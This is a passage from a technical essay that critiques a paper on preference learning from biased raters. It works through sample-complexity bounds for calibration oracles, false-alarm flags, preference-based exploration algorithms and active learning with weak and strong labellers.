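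Pooling is also close to the best that a learner can do under these rules. Each pooled label has a divergence of κ(αε), about 0.000008, so the argument from the original proof gives a minimum of about 114,500 labels for any learner without a flag. The oracle procedure uses 116. The separation between learners with and without the oracle is therefore real, but it is polynomial in 1/α. If hard questions become ten times rarer, the pooled count rises a hundredfold, to 115 million. An exponential dependence on 1/α would make it far larger.

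The restriction to one label per question matters a great deal. Statisticians have studied almost the same situation as a puzzle about coins. A bag holds many coins, and a small share α of them are heavy, meaning they land heads more often than the rest. The player wants to find a heavy coin in as few flips as possible. In preference learning, a coin corresponds to a question, a flip to a label from a new rater, and a heavy coin to a hard question.

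Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, analysed players who flip every coin the same small number of times. Such a player needs on the order of 1/(α²ε²) flips, where ε is the difference between the two kinds of coin. This matches the pooled count. A player who decides after each flip whether to continue with a coin needs only about 1/(αε²) flips, because most ordinary coins soon look unpromising and the player can drop them. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, these come to 1,000,000 and 10,000 flips, before constant factors.

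*Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) proves that the best strategy of this kind, for a player who knows α and both biases, is to always toss the coin that currently looks most likely to be heavy. It also gives an upper bound on the expected number of tosses. In the example, the bound is about 677,000 labels to find a question that is hard with 90% probability. The bound is loose, and its growth is more informative than its size. If hard questions are ten times rarer, it rises to about 6.45 million, a little less than tenfold. Because the learner does not know which world it is in, it has to search for questions that lean either way, which roughly doubles the number of labels needed. Once it finds one, the direction of the lean shows which world it is in.

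If the learner can ask several raters about the same question, the oracle reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/α instead of 1/α². Version 2 of Gaikwad's paper is inconsistent about repeated queries. Its oracle procedure repeatedly queries a single hard context, but its lower bound assumes that, on average, at most a share α of the queries fall on the hard set. That assumption fails for a learner who keeps returning to the most promising contexts.

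Pooling also depends on knowing exactly how raters behave on ordinary questions. If they choose the easy answer over the accurate one 50.1% of the time on those questions, that cancels the signal from the hard questions in the plus world. With one label per question and an unknown baseline, the learner cannot tell a bias on ordinary questions from an effect of the hard ones, just as flipping each coin once cannot distinguish a mix of differently biased coins from coins that all have the average bias. Repeated labels help because answers to the same hard question agree slightly more often than they would by chance.

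Jamieson and colleagues found that a player who flips each coin a fixed number of times needs far more flips when α and both biases are unknown. If the biases are close together, the number of flips grows with the square of 1/(αε²), which is 100 million in the example, before constant factors. Their adaptive procedure doesn't need to know these values either, and its number of flips stays within logarithmic factors of 1/(αε²). A learner with the calibration oracle avoids the problem because it never counts labels on ordinary questions.

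### False alarms

Gaikwad's theorem on imperfect flags corrects for the true positive rate τ but leaves out the false positive rate φ. It relies on the learner needing 1/(ατ) draws on average to find a flagged context that really is hard. But the learner cannot tell which flagged contexts are hard, so it has to count the labels on all of them.

Take a flag that would look good in most reports, with τ at 0.9 and φ at 0.05. Among 10,000 questions, 100 are hard and the flag marks 90 of them. It also marks 495 of the 9,900 ordinary questions. Only 90 of the 585 marked questions, about 15%, are hard. Writing ρ for this share, the learner sees a lean of ρε in the labels it buys, which here is 0.015 instead of 0.1. In the repaired model the majority rule then needs

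$$\text{labels} = \frac{\log(\gamma/\eta)}{2\,\rho^2\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{draws} = \frac{\log(\gamma/\eta)}{2\,\alpha\,\tau\,\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This comes to about 4,900 labels and 83,100 draws. Gaikwad's formula gives 12,800 draws, which is too few by a factor of 1/ρ, or 6.5. The number of labels is 42 times what the exact oracle requires.

| False positive rate φ (τ = 0.9) | Share of marked questions that are hard | Labels | Draws |
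|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 116 | 12,800 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 142 | 14,200 |
| 0.01 | 48% | 508 | 26,900 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 4,900 | 83,100 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 60,900 | 294,000 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1,150,000 | 1,280,000 |

In the last row, the flag marks 90% of all questions at random, so the learner is pooling again. Under the formula with 1/τ, 12,800 draws would still be enough to get a result.

When hard contexts are rare, a developer gains much more by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few hard contexts. Raising τ from 0.9 to 1 with φ at 0.05 lowers the number of labels from 4,900 to 4,100. Halving φ instead lowers it to 1,600. For even half of the marked questions to be hard, φ has to be about as small as α.

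These figures assume that raters split evenly on the ordinary questions that are wrongly flagged. A real detector may wrongly flag questions on which raters lean one way, for instance because it responds to a confident tone that raters also like. In the example with φ at 0.05, a lean of 1.8 percentage points on the wrongly flagged questions cancels the signal from the hard questions. With a larger lean, the majority answer points to the wrong world, and collecting more labels with the same flag makes that conclusion look more certain.

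### Flags made from the same labels

A developer without an oracle might try to compute a flag from the labels, for instance by marking every question on which raters disagree. Version 2 includes a short argument that this adds no information, based on the data-processing inequality, which holds that no calculation on a set of data can increase the divergence between two explanations of the data. If the labels have a divergence of 0.5 between the two worlds, adding a flag computed from them leaves the divergence at 0.5, so the learner could reach the same conclusions from the labels alone.

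The inequality is correct, but Gaikwad draws too much from it. In version 2, Gaikwad infers that an oracle can close the gap only by supplying information from outside the transcript, and presents the calibration oracle as an example. In the two-world model, however, the oracle's answer is the same fixed function of the context in both worlds, and the transcript already contains the context, so the inequality rules out any benefit from this oracle too. In the repaired model, the transcript does not contain the location of the hard set, and the oracle raises the information per draw a hundredfold, from 0.000008 to 0.00081.

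The argument also applies only to labels the learner already has. A flag computed from early labels can help the learner decide which labels to collect next. The player with the bag of coins uses only earlier tosses to decide which coin to toss next, and needs fewer tosses than a player who flips each coin once, by a factor of about 1/α. Version 2 excludes this gain by assuming that no learner can increase its share of hard contexts without an oracle.

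Choosing which question to ask next helps only if the raters' answers differ between the two worlds. Their answers to the question about the aeroplane are the same in both, so a better choice of questions cannot help while the same raters answer them.

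## Settings where the number of queries does grow exponentially

In the repaired two-world model, the calibration oracle reduces the number of labels by a factor that is a power of 1/α. In other problems, the number of queries can differ exponentially between learners, for several unrelated reasons. In some of these problems, a learner can avoid needing exponentially many queries by choosing its questions well, without any information about where raters err. In others, no choice of questions helps, and the learner needs something like the oracle.

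### Finding a threshold on a line

Suppose the company with the assistant for schoolchildren can score every prompt's reading level from 0 to 1, and the scores are spread evenly over that range. A short answer is better below some unknown threshold, and a detailed one is better above it. Raters always choose the better answer, and the policy incurs a loss of 1 for each wrong choice, so the gap η equals the share of prompts between the true threshold and the learner's guess.

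A learner that requests labels for random prompts learns the most from the nearest labelled prompt on each side of the threshold. With n labels, neighbouring prompts are about 1/n apart, so the learner needs about 1/η labels to locate the threshold to within η. Binary search instead starts with a prompt at 0.5. If raters prefer the detailed answer, the threshold is below 0.5 and the next prompt is at 0.25; otherwise, the next prompt is at 0.75. Each label halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so about log₂(1/η) labels are enough.

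| Tolerated gap η | Random labels, about | Binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

The saving applies only to labels. The learner still has to draw about 1/η prompts to have one near every point it might ask about.

The effect of noise depends on where it occurs. If raters choose the better answer 60% of the time at every reading level, binary search can ask several raters at each step and follow the majority. With about 230 labels per step, ten steps find the threshold to within 0.001 at least 90% of the time, using about 2,300 labels in total. By the same calculation as in the two-world bound, random labelling needs at least 11,300 labels to distinguish two thresholds 0.001 apart. For a precision of one in a million, binary search needs about 5,300 labels and random labelling needs at least 11 million, so the saving is still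 exponential.

Preference labels rarely have such even noise. Near the threshold the two answers are almost equally good, so under the Bradley-Terry model raters choose almost at random. Suppose the difference in reward is four times the distance from the threshold. At a distance of 0.01, raters pick the better answer only 51% of the time. The information in a label shrinks with the square of its bias, as in Gaikwad's formula for κ, so the last steps of the search take nearly all the labels. The majority rule needs about 11,500 labels at that distance, and halving the distance quadruples the number.

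The number of queries binary search needs therefore grows as 1/η² instead of log(1/η). Labelling randomly chosen prompts can do almost as well if the learner fits the Bradley-Terry curve to all its labels, because prompts far from the threshold also help to locate the curve. With the threshold in the middle of the scale, querying only at the threshold takes about a quarter fewer labels. A learner that does not assume the Bradley-Terry shape must rely on labels close to the threshold. Targeting then saves more, reducing the number of labels from order 1/η³ to order 1/η², but the saving is still polynomial.

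Binary search is also more vulnerable to systematic errors. Suppose the true threshold is 0.3 and raters consistently answer wrongly between 0.49 and 0.51, perhaps because those prompts share a topic the raters misunderstand. The first label, at 0.5, sends the search into the upper half, and asking more raters only repeats the mistake. The search ends near 0.51, and the policy is wrong on about 21% of prompts, although the hard set contains only 2% of them. A learner that queries random prompts and picks the threshold that disagrees with the fewest labels still finds 0.3. With a calibration oracle, binary search could skip the range where raters err and query at 0.48 instead.

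### One faulty cell among many

Suppose that d yes-or-no features describe each prompt, such as whether it mentions a number or concerns physics. These features divide the prompts into 2^d equally common cells. In exactly one cell, raters consistently prefer the wrong answer. They are just as confident there as elsewhere, so their labels do not reveal which cell it is. However, a trusted label from a cell shows whether the raters are wrong in that cell.

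No cell looks more suspicious than another, so the learner can only try them in turn. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that finding one special item among k takes about (k + 1)/2 queries on average. With 2^d cells, that is about 2^(d−1) trusted labels, or 524,000 for 20 features. With the calibration oracle, one trusted label is enough, because the learner knows which cell to ask about. The learner may still have to draw about a million prompts to get one from that cell, unless it can write a suitable prompt itself.

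The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features d, but only in proportion to 1/α, where α = 2^−d is the share of prompts in the faulty cell. A small α also limits the harm. With 20 features and prompts spread evenly over the cells, the policy gives the wrong answer about once in a million uses. If avoiding one wrong answer is worth one trusted label, searching for the faulty cell is worthwhile only if the policy will be used more than about 550 billion times.

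This changes if something steers the system towards the faulty cell. Gaikwad describes such steering with exponential tilting, which multiplies the weight of each context by a factor that grows exponentially with its score s(x):

$$q_\theta(x) = \frac{\mu(x)\,e^{\theta s(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[e^{\theta s}\right]}$$

Here μ is the original distribution of contexts and θ is the tilt, or the strength of optimisation. Dividing by the average makes the new weights add up to 1. If the hard set contains 1% of contexts and each of them scores one unit higher than every ordinary context, a tilt of 5 gives it a weight of

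$$\frac{0.01\,e^{5}}{0.01\,e^{5} + 0.99} = \frac{1.484}{2.474} \approx 0.60$$

Each additional unit of tilt multiplies the odds of landing in the hard set by e, about 2.7.

| Tilt θ | Weight of a 1% hard set | Weight of one cell in 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.014% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| 15 | over 99.99% | 76% |

A single cell among 2^d gets half of the weight at a tilt of about 0.69d, which is 14 for 20 features and 28 for 40. The required tilt grows linearly with the number of features, while the number of trusted labels needed in a blind search doubles with each added feature. An optimiser that samples may have to examine as many items as there are cells, but each item takes only one evaluation of the reward model.

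In ordinary RLHF, users write the prompts and training changes only the responses. The same formula then applies to the responses within each context, with θ = 1/λ, where λ is the penalty multiplier, so a tilt of θ = 5 corresponds to λ = 0.2. Tilting the contexts better describes a system that influences what it sees next, such as an agent that decides which web page to open.

The direction of the drift also depends on the scores. Gaikwad proves that the weight of the hard set rises when its contexts score above the current average. Biased feedback need not produce this condition, although Gaikwad argues that it does. The score in Gaikwad's formula is the predicted advantage of one fixed response over the other, so swapping the names of the two responses reverses the sign of the score and the direction of the drift. If hard contexts score one unit lower than the others, a tilt of 5 reduces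 their weight from 1% to 0.007%.

When optimisation concentrates on the hard set, it makes the fault easier to find. At a tilt of 5, an auditor who samples from the tilted distribution spends 60% of trusted labels on the 1% hard set, and so needs fewer than two labels on average to hit it. The audit has to take place after optimisation and before the system goes into use. It misses faults that lower the score, such as good answers that raters undervalue.

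### Rewards that are almost linear

Learners usually avoid checking every option by assuming that similar options have similar rewards. They often describe each option by d numbers, again called features, and predict its reward as a weighted sum of them. If some weighted sum is exactly right and rewards contain no noise, d well-chosen queries are enough to find the weights. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the best weighted sum is only approximate, with an error of at most ζ on every option.

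They proved that learning can then take exponentially many attempts. In their example, an agent moves through a binary tree, going left or right at each step, and exactly one leaf gives a reward of 1. Each leaf has a feature vector of length 1, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. A d-dimensional space can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

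A linear model can predict the rewards by using the feature vector of the rewarded leaf as its weights. The predicted reward is 1 at that leaf and within ζ of zero at every other leaf, so the model is accurate everywhere. Random vectors have this property with reasonable probability, and anyone can draw them without knowing which leaf has the reward, so the features don't help the agent find it. The agent has to try leaves one at a time, as in the search for the faulty cell.

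A tree with 20 levels has about 524,000 leaves. For ζ = 0.1, about 10,500 features are enough for this construction, or one for every 50 leaves. Even with a linear model accurate to within 0.1, the agent needs about 262,000 attempts on average. Du and colleagues prove that the number of attempts still grows exponentially when the agent knows the layout of the tree and can jump to any point in it.

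Lattimore and colleagues worked out how much accuracy a learner can get cheaply. They consider a single choice among many options with noise-free rewards, and their learner queries a small core set of options. It chooses these so that the features of every other option are a moderate combination of theirs, then fits the weights by least squares and picks the option with the highest predicted reward. The errors in the core set can add up in a prediction, but they grow by a factor of only about √(2d). At most 4d log log d + 16 queries are therefore enough whenever

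$$\eta > 2\zeta\left(1 + \sqrt{2d}\right)$$

For a smaller tolerated gap, they show that some sets of features force any learner to make at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\left(\frac{\zeta}{\eta}\right)^{2}\right)$$

queries, provided there are enough options. With 200 features and ζ = 0.01, about 1,350 queries guarantee a gap slightly above 0.42, however many options there are. A gap barely above 0.01 can take more than 30 billion queries. For a gap of 0.02 the lower bound is only about 250, so the two formulas leave a wide range between cheap and exponential undecided.

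Ordinary prediction avoids this difficulty. Lattimore and colleagues note that with n random examples, the average squared error of a fitted linear model is of order d/n + ζ², so the number of features d does not multiply ζ. The average hardly changes if the model is badly wrong on one option in a million, but a learner that has to find the best option must account for that error, because that option could be the best one.

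*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019), written within weeks of the original result, reconciled it with earlier proofs that such problems are easy. The difficulty depends on ζ√d, where ζ is the error in approximating the reward and d is the number of features. The hard examples require ζ√d to be at least √(8 log k) for k options. For a tolerated gap of 0.25, a learner is guaranteed to succeed quickly when ζ√d is at most 0.01. With 100 features and ζ = 0.001, about 2,800 trials are enough. Van Roy and Dong explain that a large number of arbitrary features can approximate almost any reward by brute force, but a few features can achieve a small error only if they contain real information about the reward.

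In a later version of their paper, Du and colleagues accept that the two follow-up papers settle how the difficulty depends on ζ and d. They maintain that the problem is not artificial, since almost any choice of random features makes the tree hard. They also note that if the best policy is linear in the features and an expert demonstrates it, the learner can copy the expert with a polynomial number of examples. In the tree, one demonstration leads straight to the leaf with the reward. A calibration oracle could also end the search by marking a single leaf, because an agent that predicts zero reward everywhere is wrong only there.

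### Comparisons that one response nearly always wins

Preference learning can require exponentially many queries even when raters make no systematic errors. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of the logistic curve falls from its maximum of 0.25 for evenly matched responses to about 0.000045 when their rewards differ by 10. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reports that the reciprocal of the smallest slope appears as a factor in many earlier bounds for preference learning. This factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards and is about 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5.

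Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 11, but it is unknown which is which, and a poor response has a reward of 0. Raters prefer the response with reward 10 to the poor one 99.995% of the time, and the response with reward 11 to the poor one 99.998% of the time. If the learner only compares the good responses with the poor one, it needs at least 55,000 labels to identify the better response with a 10% chance of error. If it compares the two good responses directly, raters pick the better one 73% of the time, and a majority vote over 22 labels is enough.

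Online preference learning, in which the learner generates new responses and collects labels on them during training, can easily end up relying on comparisons that require many queries. Some algorithms compare a response from the policy in training with one from the reference policy. As the policy improves, its responses win nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer help improve it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, designed an algorithm called SE-POPO that replaces the partner at intervals:

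1. Start with the reference policy as the partner.
2. Train a new policy for a fixed number of rounds, comparing its responses with the partner's. In each round, favour reward functions that fit the labels and under which the new policy would often beat the partner.
3. Make the resulting policy the new partner and return to step 2. The number of repetitions is about R, the range of the rewards.

If the partner is poor, the best response beats it almost every time. A policy trained to match that win rate has to be better than the partner by a fixed amount, even though its labels cannot show exactly how good it is. The next partner is therefore stronger. Once the new policy's response is no more than one unit of reward above the partner's, Chen and colleagues prove that its shortfall from the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. Win rates are then a useful measure of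 quality, and no exponential factor appears. The number of labels is of order

$$\frac{d\,R^{7}}{\eta^{2}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in a linear model of the preferences. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the penalty for leaving the reference policy becomes small.

A polynomial bound can be larger than an exponential one when the range R is moderate. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million, while e^R is only about 22,000. Ignoring constants, R⁷ falls below e^R once R exceeds about 21.5, and below e^(2R), the factor that several older bounds imply, once R exceeds about 6.6. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* gives questions with objectively correct answers as an example of heavily skewed preferences, for which R would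 be large.

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds of training, a simplified version of SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration. A separate test compared two ways of choosing the response pairs. When both responses came from the current policy, the policy's win rate against the original model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. When one came from the reference policy instead, the rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. These results are consistent with the explanation for the slow learning, but they do not measure how the number of queries grows with the reward range.

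Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some earlier algorithms can need exponentially many queries, so the exponential term in their bounds is not due to loose analysis. In one example, one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. The algorithm draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy and favours those whose advantage over a fixed baseline is uncertain. If it misses the best response in the first round, it almost always compares the two bad ones after that. Those labels don't reduce its uncertainty about the best response, which it has only a tiny chance of trying in each later round.

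With probability at least 16%, the gap stays at ½ or more for about ½exp(r/λ) rounds, where r is the largest reward the algorithm considers possible. When r/λ is 10, this is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan report that λ is typically around 0.01 to 0.02. With r = 1 and λ = 0.02, the number of rounds exceeds 10²¹.

Always taking the partner from the reference policy does not solve the problem. In a second example, the reference policy almost always produces a worthless response, and the learner cannot tell which of two good responses is better because both beat it every time. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the policy of the previous round. For this method they bound the regret, which is the sum of the gaps over all T rounds, by a quantity of order

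$$T^{(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+2)}$$

with only polynomial dependence on the reward range and the number of responses. For λ = 0.02 the exponent is 0.505, close to the usual 0.5, and for λ = 1 it is 0.67. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown of this kind is the price of removing the exponential factor. Their proof covers a single context, whereas the analysis of SE-POPO allows many prompts but needs λ to shrink as training gets longer.

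GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses both responses at once, picking the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus is zero for two identical responses, which discourages uninformative comparisons. As learning proceeds, both responses come close to the best one, so most comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve. The leading term of the resulting regret bound depends on the slope there and has no exponential factor. The factor of 22,000 remains in a smaller term, which can still matter early in training.

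None of these methods uses information about where raters err. They choose partners based on estimated rewards and past labels, and their guarantees assume that raters' choices reflect the true reward apart from random noise. On the aeroplane question, they would therefore confirm the wrong answer, as other forms of active learning do.

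## Learning where a cheap labeller differs from an expert

An aeronautical engineer can answer the aeroplane question that ordinary raters get wrong, but the company with the assistant for schoolchildren cannot afford to have an engineer judge every comparison. It has to find out which comparisons need an expert. Gaikwad assumes a flag that identifies them. Ten years earlier, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, designed a learner that uses paid labels to identify them.

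Their learner can ask a strong labeller, whose answers are expensive and treated as correct, or a weak labeller, whose answers are cheap and may be wrong on any kind of input. In their example, a physician and a medical resident label the same medical images. In preference learning, each item is a comparison, and the strong labeller supplies the trusted labels. The aim is to train a model whose choices match the expert's with as few trusted labels as possible, and cheap labels are not counted.

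### Missed differences and false alarms

An obvious plan is to have the raters and the expert answer the same sample of comparisons, then train a classifier to predict where they disagree. Zhang and Chaudhuri call this a difference classifier. It is an estimated flag whose hard set is the comparisons on which the raters and the expert disagree. The expert then answers the comparisons it marks, and the raters answer the rest.

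This plan can fail however many labels the learner collects. Suppose the company has 10,000 comparisons, 2,000 of them about physics. A panel of raters picks the worse response on 800 of the physics comparisons and the better response on everything else. The available flags can only mark whole subjects. Flagging physics catches all 800 errors but also marks 1,200 correct labels. Flagging nothing makes only 800 mistakes, so a classifier trained to minimize mistakes flags nothing. All 800 wrong labels then go into the training set, and a model flexible enough to fit them picks the wrong response on 8% of comparisons. The share would still be 8% with a million comparisons in the same proportions.

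A false alarm uses up one trusted label, while a missed difference leaves a wrong label in the training set, where nobody checks it again. In the two-world model, false alarms did more damage than misses because the learner discarded every unmarked context. Here the learner keeps the unmarked comparisons with the raters' labels, and the expert answers the marked ones correctly whether or not they needed checking.

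Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the flag to mark as few comparisons as possible while keeping the share of missed differences below a cap. With a cap of 1%, the flag in the example may miss at most 100 differences, so it has to mark physics. The expert then answers 2,000 comparisons instead of 10,000, and 1,200 of those answers only confirm the raters' choices. In the published algorithm, the cap is 1/256 of the learner's current target error, so it tightens as the learner becomes more accurate.

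### Training the flag only where models disagree

The flag takes more comparisons to train when the cap on missed differences is strict. Let η be the tolerated excess error, meaning how much more often the final model may be wrong than the best available one. To keep missed differences at about η, both labellers have to answer on the order of d′/η comparisons, where d′ is the VC dimension of the available flags (the largest number of items they can mark in every possible pattern). When η is 0.01, that is about 100d′ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

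Zhang and Chaudhuri reduce the number of expert labels needed to train the flag by building on disagreement-based active learning. Such a learner keeps every candidate model that fits the labels well and requests labels only for comparisons on which those models disagree. If they all predict the same response, the learner records it without requesting a label. Rater errors on these comparisons do no harm, so the flag needs to be accurate only on the disputed ones. If 5% of comparisons are disputed, the number of expert labels falls from about 100d′ to about 5d′.

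The algorithm runs in rounds and halves its target error each time:

1. Fit the best model to the labels so far. For each new comparison, fit a second model that has to make the opposite choice on it. If the second model fits the labels much worse, treat the comparison as settled; otherwise, treat it as disputed.
2. Ask both labellers about a sample of disputed comparisons and train a new flag under the cap.
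3. Draw fresh comparisons. Record the best model's choice on the settled ones, ask the expert about the disputed ones that the flag marks, and ask the raters about the other disputed ones.
4. Refit the model, drop the candidates that now fit too badly, and start the next round.

The flag needs retraining in every round because the disputed region changes as candidates drop out.

The constants in the proof are far too large to use in practice. With η at 0.01, 5% of comparisons disputed, d′ at 10 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula for step 2 gives about 51 million comparisons that both the cheap labeller and the expert must label. The theorems are more useful for showing how the number of labels needed grows than for calculating how many to collect.

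### When the flag pays for itself

Let ν be the error of the best candidate model, measured against the expert's labels. Take all the candidates that differ from this best model on at most a share r of items, and let S_r be the set of items on which any two of them disagree. Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that for every r, and every miss rate m above zero, at least one available flag satisfies both of these conditions:

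$$P(\text{unmarked, labels differ, } x \in S_r) \le m \qquad\quad P(\text{marked, } x \in S_r) \le F(r, m)$$

The condition on misses is enough for the consistency theorem, and it is easy to meet because a flag that marks everything never misses a difference. Under the theorem, the final model's error is at most ν + η with a probability as close to 1 as the developer chooses, even though many of its training labels came from the raters. This holds even if no candidate model fits the expert's labels perfectly.

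The function F determines the saving, because it limits how many disputed items go to the expert. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of trusted labels is at most

$$\sup_{r \ge \eta} \frac{F(2\nu + r,\, r/1024) + r}{2\nu + r}\; d\left(1 + \frac{\nu^2}{\eta^2}\right) \;+\; c\, d'\left(1 + \frac{\nu}{\eta}\right)$$

where d is the VC dimension of the candidate models. The disagreement coefficient c is the largest ratio between the size of S_r and r, for r of at least 2ν + η. It is large when models that are individually close to the best one still disagree with each other over a wide region. The part of the formula containing d pays for training the model, and the part containing d′ pays for training the flag. A learner that asks only the expert needs about cd(1 + ν²/η²) labels.

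Suppose c is 5, d and d′ are both 10, the best model is wrong on 5% of comparisons, and the flag marks a fifth of the disputed region at every stage. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give these counts.

| Tolerated excess error η | Expert only | Training the model with a flag | Training the flag | Total with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 1,300 | 520 | 300 | 820 |
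| 0.001 | 125,050 | 50,020 | 2,550 | 52,570 |

The flag costs more than it saves when the company needs only a rough model, but its cost becomes negligible as the company needs a more accurate one. This is because confirming that an error almost never occurs takes fewer comparisons than measuring a common error precisely. If a flag misses nothing in 300 random comparisons, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, whereas measuring an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 comparisons.

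If some candidate model matches the expert perfectly, ν is zero and training the model also takes few labels. In the example, the expert-only learner then needs about 50 labels and the learner with a flag needs 70. The flag saves labels only if it is simpler than the model. If d′ is 2, for instance, the learner with a flag needs 30.

The flag may also save no expert labels. If the raters are wrong throughout the disputed region, the flag has to mark all of it, and the bound is no better than for the expert alone. Zhang and Chaudhuri discuss a weak labeller that errs only near the decision boundary, where the better answer changes from one response to the other. The flag saves labels in the early rounds, but later queries concentrate near the boundary and all go to the expert. They suggest dropping the weak labeller at that point. Preference labels may well follow this pattern, since raters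 are least reliable when two responses are almost equally good.

Zhang and Chaudhuri work out the saving for linear models. Each item is a point in a d-dimensional ball, with points spread evenly, and each model divides the ball with a flat surface through its centre. A flag marks the items on which some pair of these models would disagree, which form two opposite wedges. In many dimensions, surfaces that are each close to the best one tilt in many different directions, so together they dispute a region about √d times as large as the share of points on which any one of them differs from the best. The expert-only learner pays for this whole region and needs about

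$$d^{3/2}\left(1 + \frac{\nu^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

labels. If a flag that marks a share g of items misses no differences, the combined learner needs about

$$d\,\max\left(\frac{g}{\nu}, 1\right)\left(1 + \frac{\nu^2}{\eta^2}\right) + d^{3/2}\left(1 + \frac{\nu}{\eta}\right)$$

With 100 dimensions, ν = 0.02, η = 0.001 and g = 0.04, this is about 101,000 labels instead of 401,000. The saving disappears once g reaches √d × ν, which is 20% of items here.

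A developer may not want to follow the expert entirely. Zhang and Chaudhuri also analyse a target that takes the expert's label with probability 1 − β and the raters' label with probability β. The bound on the number of trusted labels then falls to roughly 1 − β times the original.

The example with the panel left out random noise, which this method handles badly. If 73% of raters prefer the better response, a single rater's label differs from the expert's 27% of the time. The comparison is not in the hard set, because a large enough panel would get it right. But if the flag leaves it unmarked, it will miss a difference 27% of the time, so a strict cap on missed differences sends the comparison to the expert. Even the majority vote of 11 such raters differs from the expert's label about 5% of the time. Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their algorithm suits a biased weak labeller and does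 worse when weak labels are random corruptions of the expert's.

### Asking the expert at random

Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, dropped the requirement that a simple, accurate flag exists. Their algorithm, WL-AC, has a weak label for every disputed item and queries the expert on a random subset of those items. It uses the expert's answers to correct the average effect of the weak labeller's errors, so it need not find each error.

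Suppose a policy h chooses between the two responses in a comparison. Write w for the raters' choice and y for the expert's. The algorithm asks the expert with probability p, and Q is 1 if it asks and 0 if it does not. The policy's recorded loss is

$$\ell = \mathbf{1}[h \ne w] + \frac{Q}{p}\Big(\mathbf{1}[h \ne y] - \mathbf{1}[h \ne w]\Big)$$

where each indicator is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 otherwise. Because the decision to ask is random, it does not depend on the labels, and the average of Q/p is p/p, or 1. The raters' terms then cancel:

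$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbf{1}[h \ne w] + \mathbf{1}[h \ne y] - \mathbf{1}[h \ne w] = \mathbf{1}[h \ne y]$$

On average, the recorded loss therefore equals the loss against the expert's choice, even if the raters are always wrong. For the aeroplane question, where A is right and the raters chose B, a p of 0.1 gives these values:

| Policy's choice | True loss | Recorded without the engineer (90% of the time) | Recorded with the engineer (10% of the time) | Average |
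|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | −9 | 0 |

Statisticians call such a loss doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the raters or the recorded query probabilities are correct. It is biased if both are wrong. Correct probabilities remove the bias that wrong raters introduce, and if the raters are right, the correction is zero, so errors in the probabilities do not matter.

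The method replaces bias with random variation. When the raters are right, the recorded loss is exact whether or not the learner asks the expert. When they are wrong, the recorded loss depends on whether the learner asks, and might be 0 in one case and 10 in the other. Suppose two policies make different choices on 4,000 of the company's 10,000 comparisons, the raters are wrong on 8% of those 4,000, and the learner asks the expert about a random 5% of all comparisons. The estimated difference between the policies' error rates then has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If the learner ignored the raters and gave each trusted label a weight of 1/p, the standard deviation would be 2.8 points, and reducing it to 1.6 would take about 1,400 trusted labels instead of 500.

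In this calculation, the variance is proportional to four times the raters' error rate. When raters misjudge more than a quarter of the comparisons, the correction adds more noise than their labels remove. WL-AC guards against this by testing the weak labeller at the start of each block of data. If the weak labels are less accurate than the current best model on the disputed items, or if testing them would cost too much, WL-AC ignores them for that block. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, WL-AC never needs more trusted labels than the same learner without a weak labeller.

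Their bound on the saving depends on the ratio between the weak labeller's highest and lowest error rates within the disputed region. Let N be the number of trusted labels that the learner would need without weak labels. With weak labels, and leaving aside the labels used for testing, the number is of order N times this ratio times the highest error rate, and at most of order N. If raters are wrong 5% of the time on every comparison, the ratio is 1 and the bound falls to 5% of N. If they are wrong 55% of the time on hard contexts and 5% elsewhere, the ratio is 11. Multiplying 11 by 0.55 gives about 6, so the bound does not guarantee a saving.

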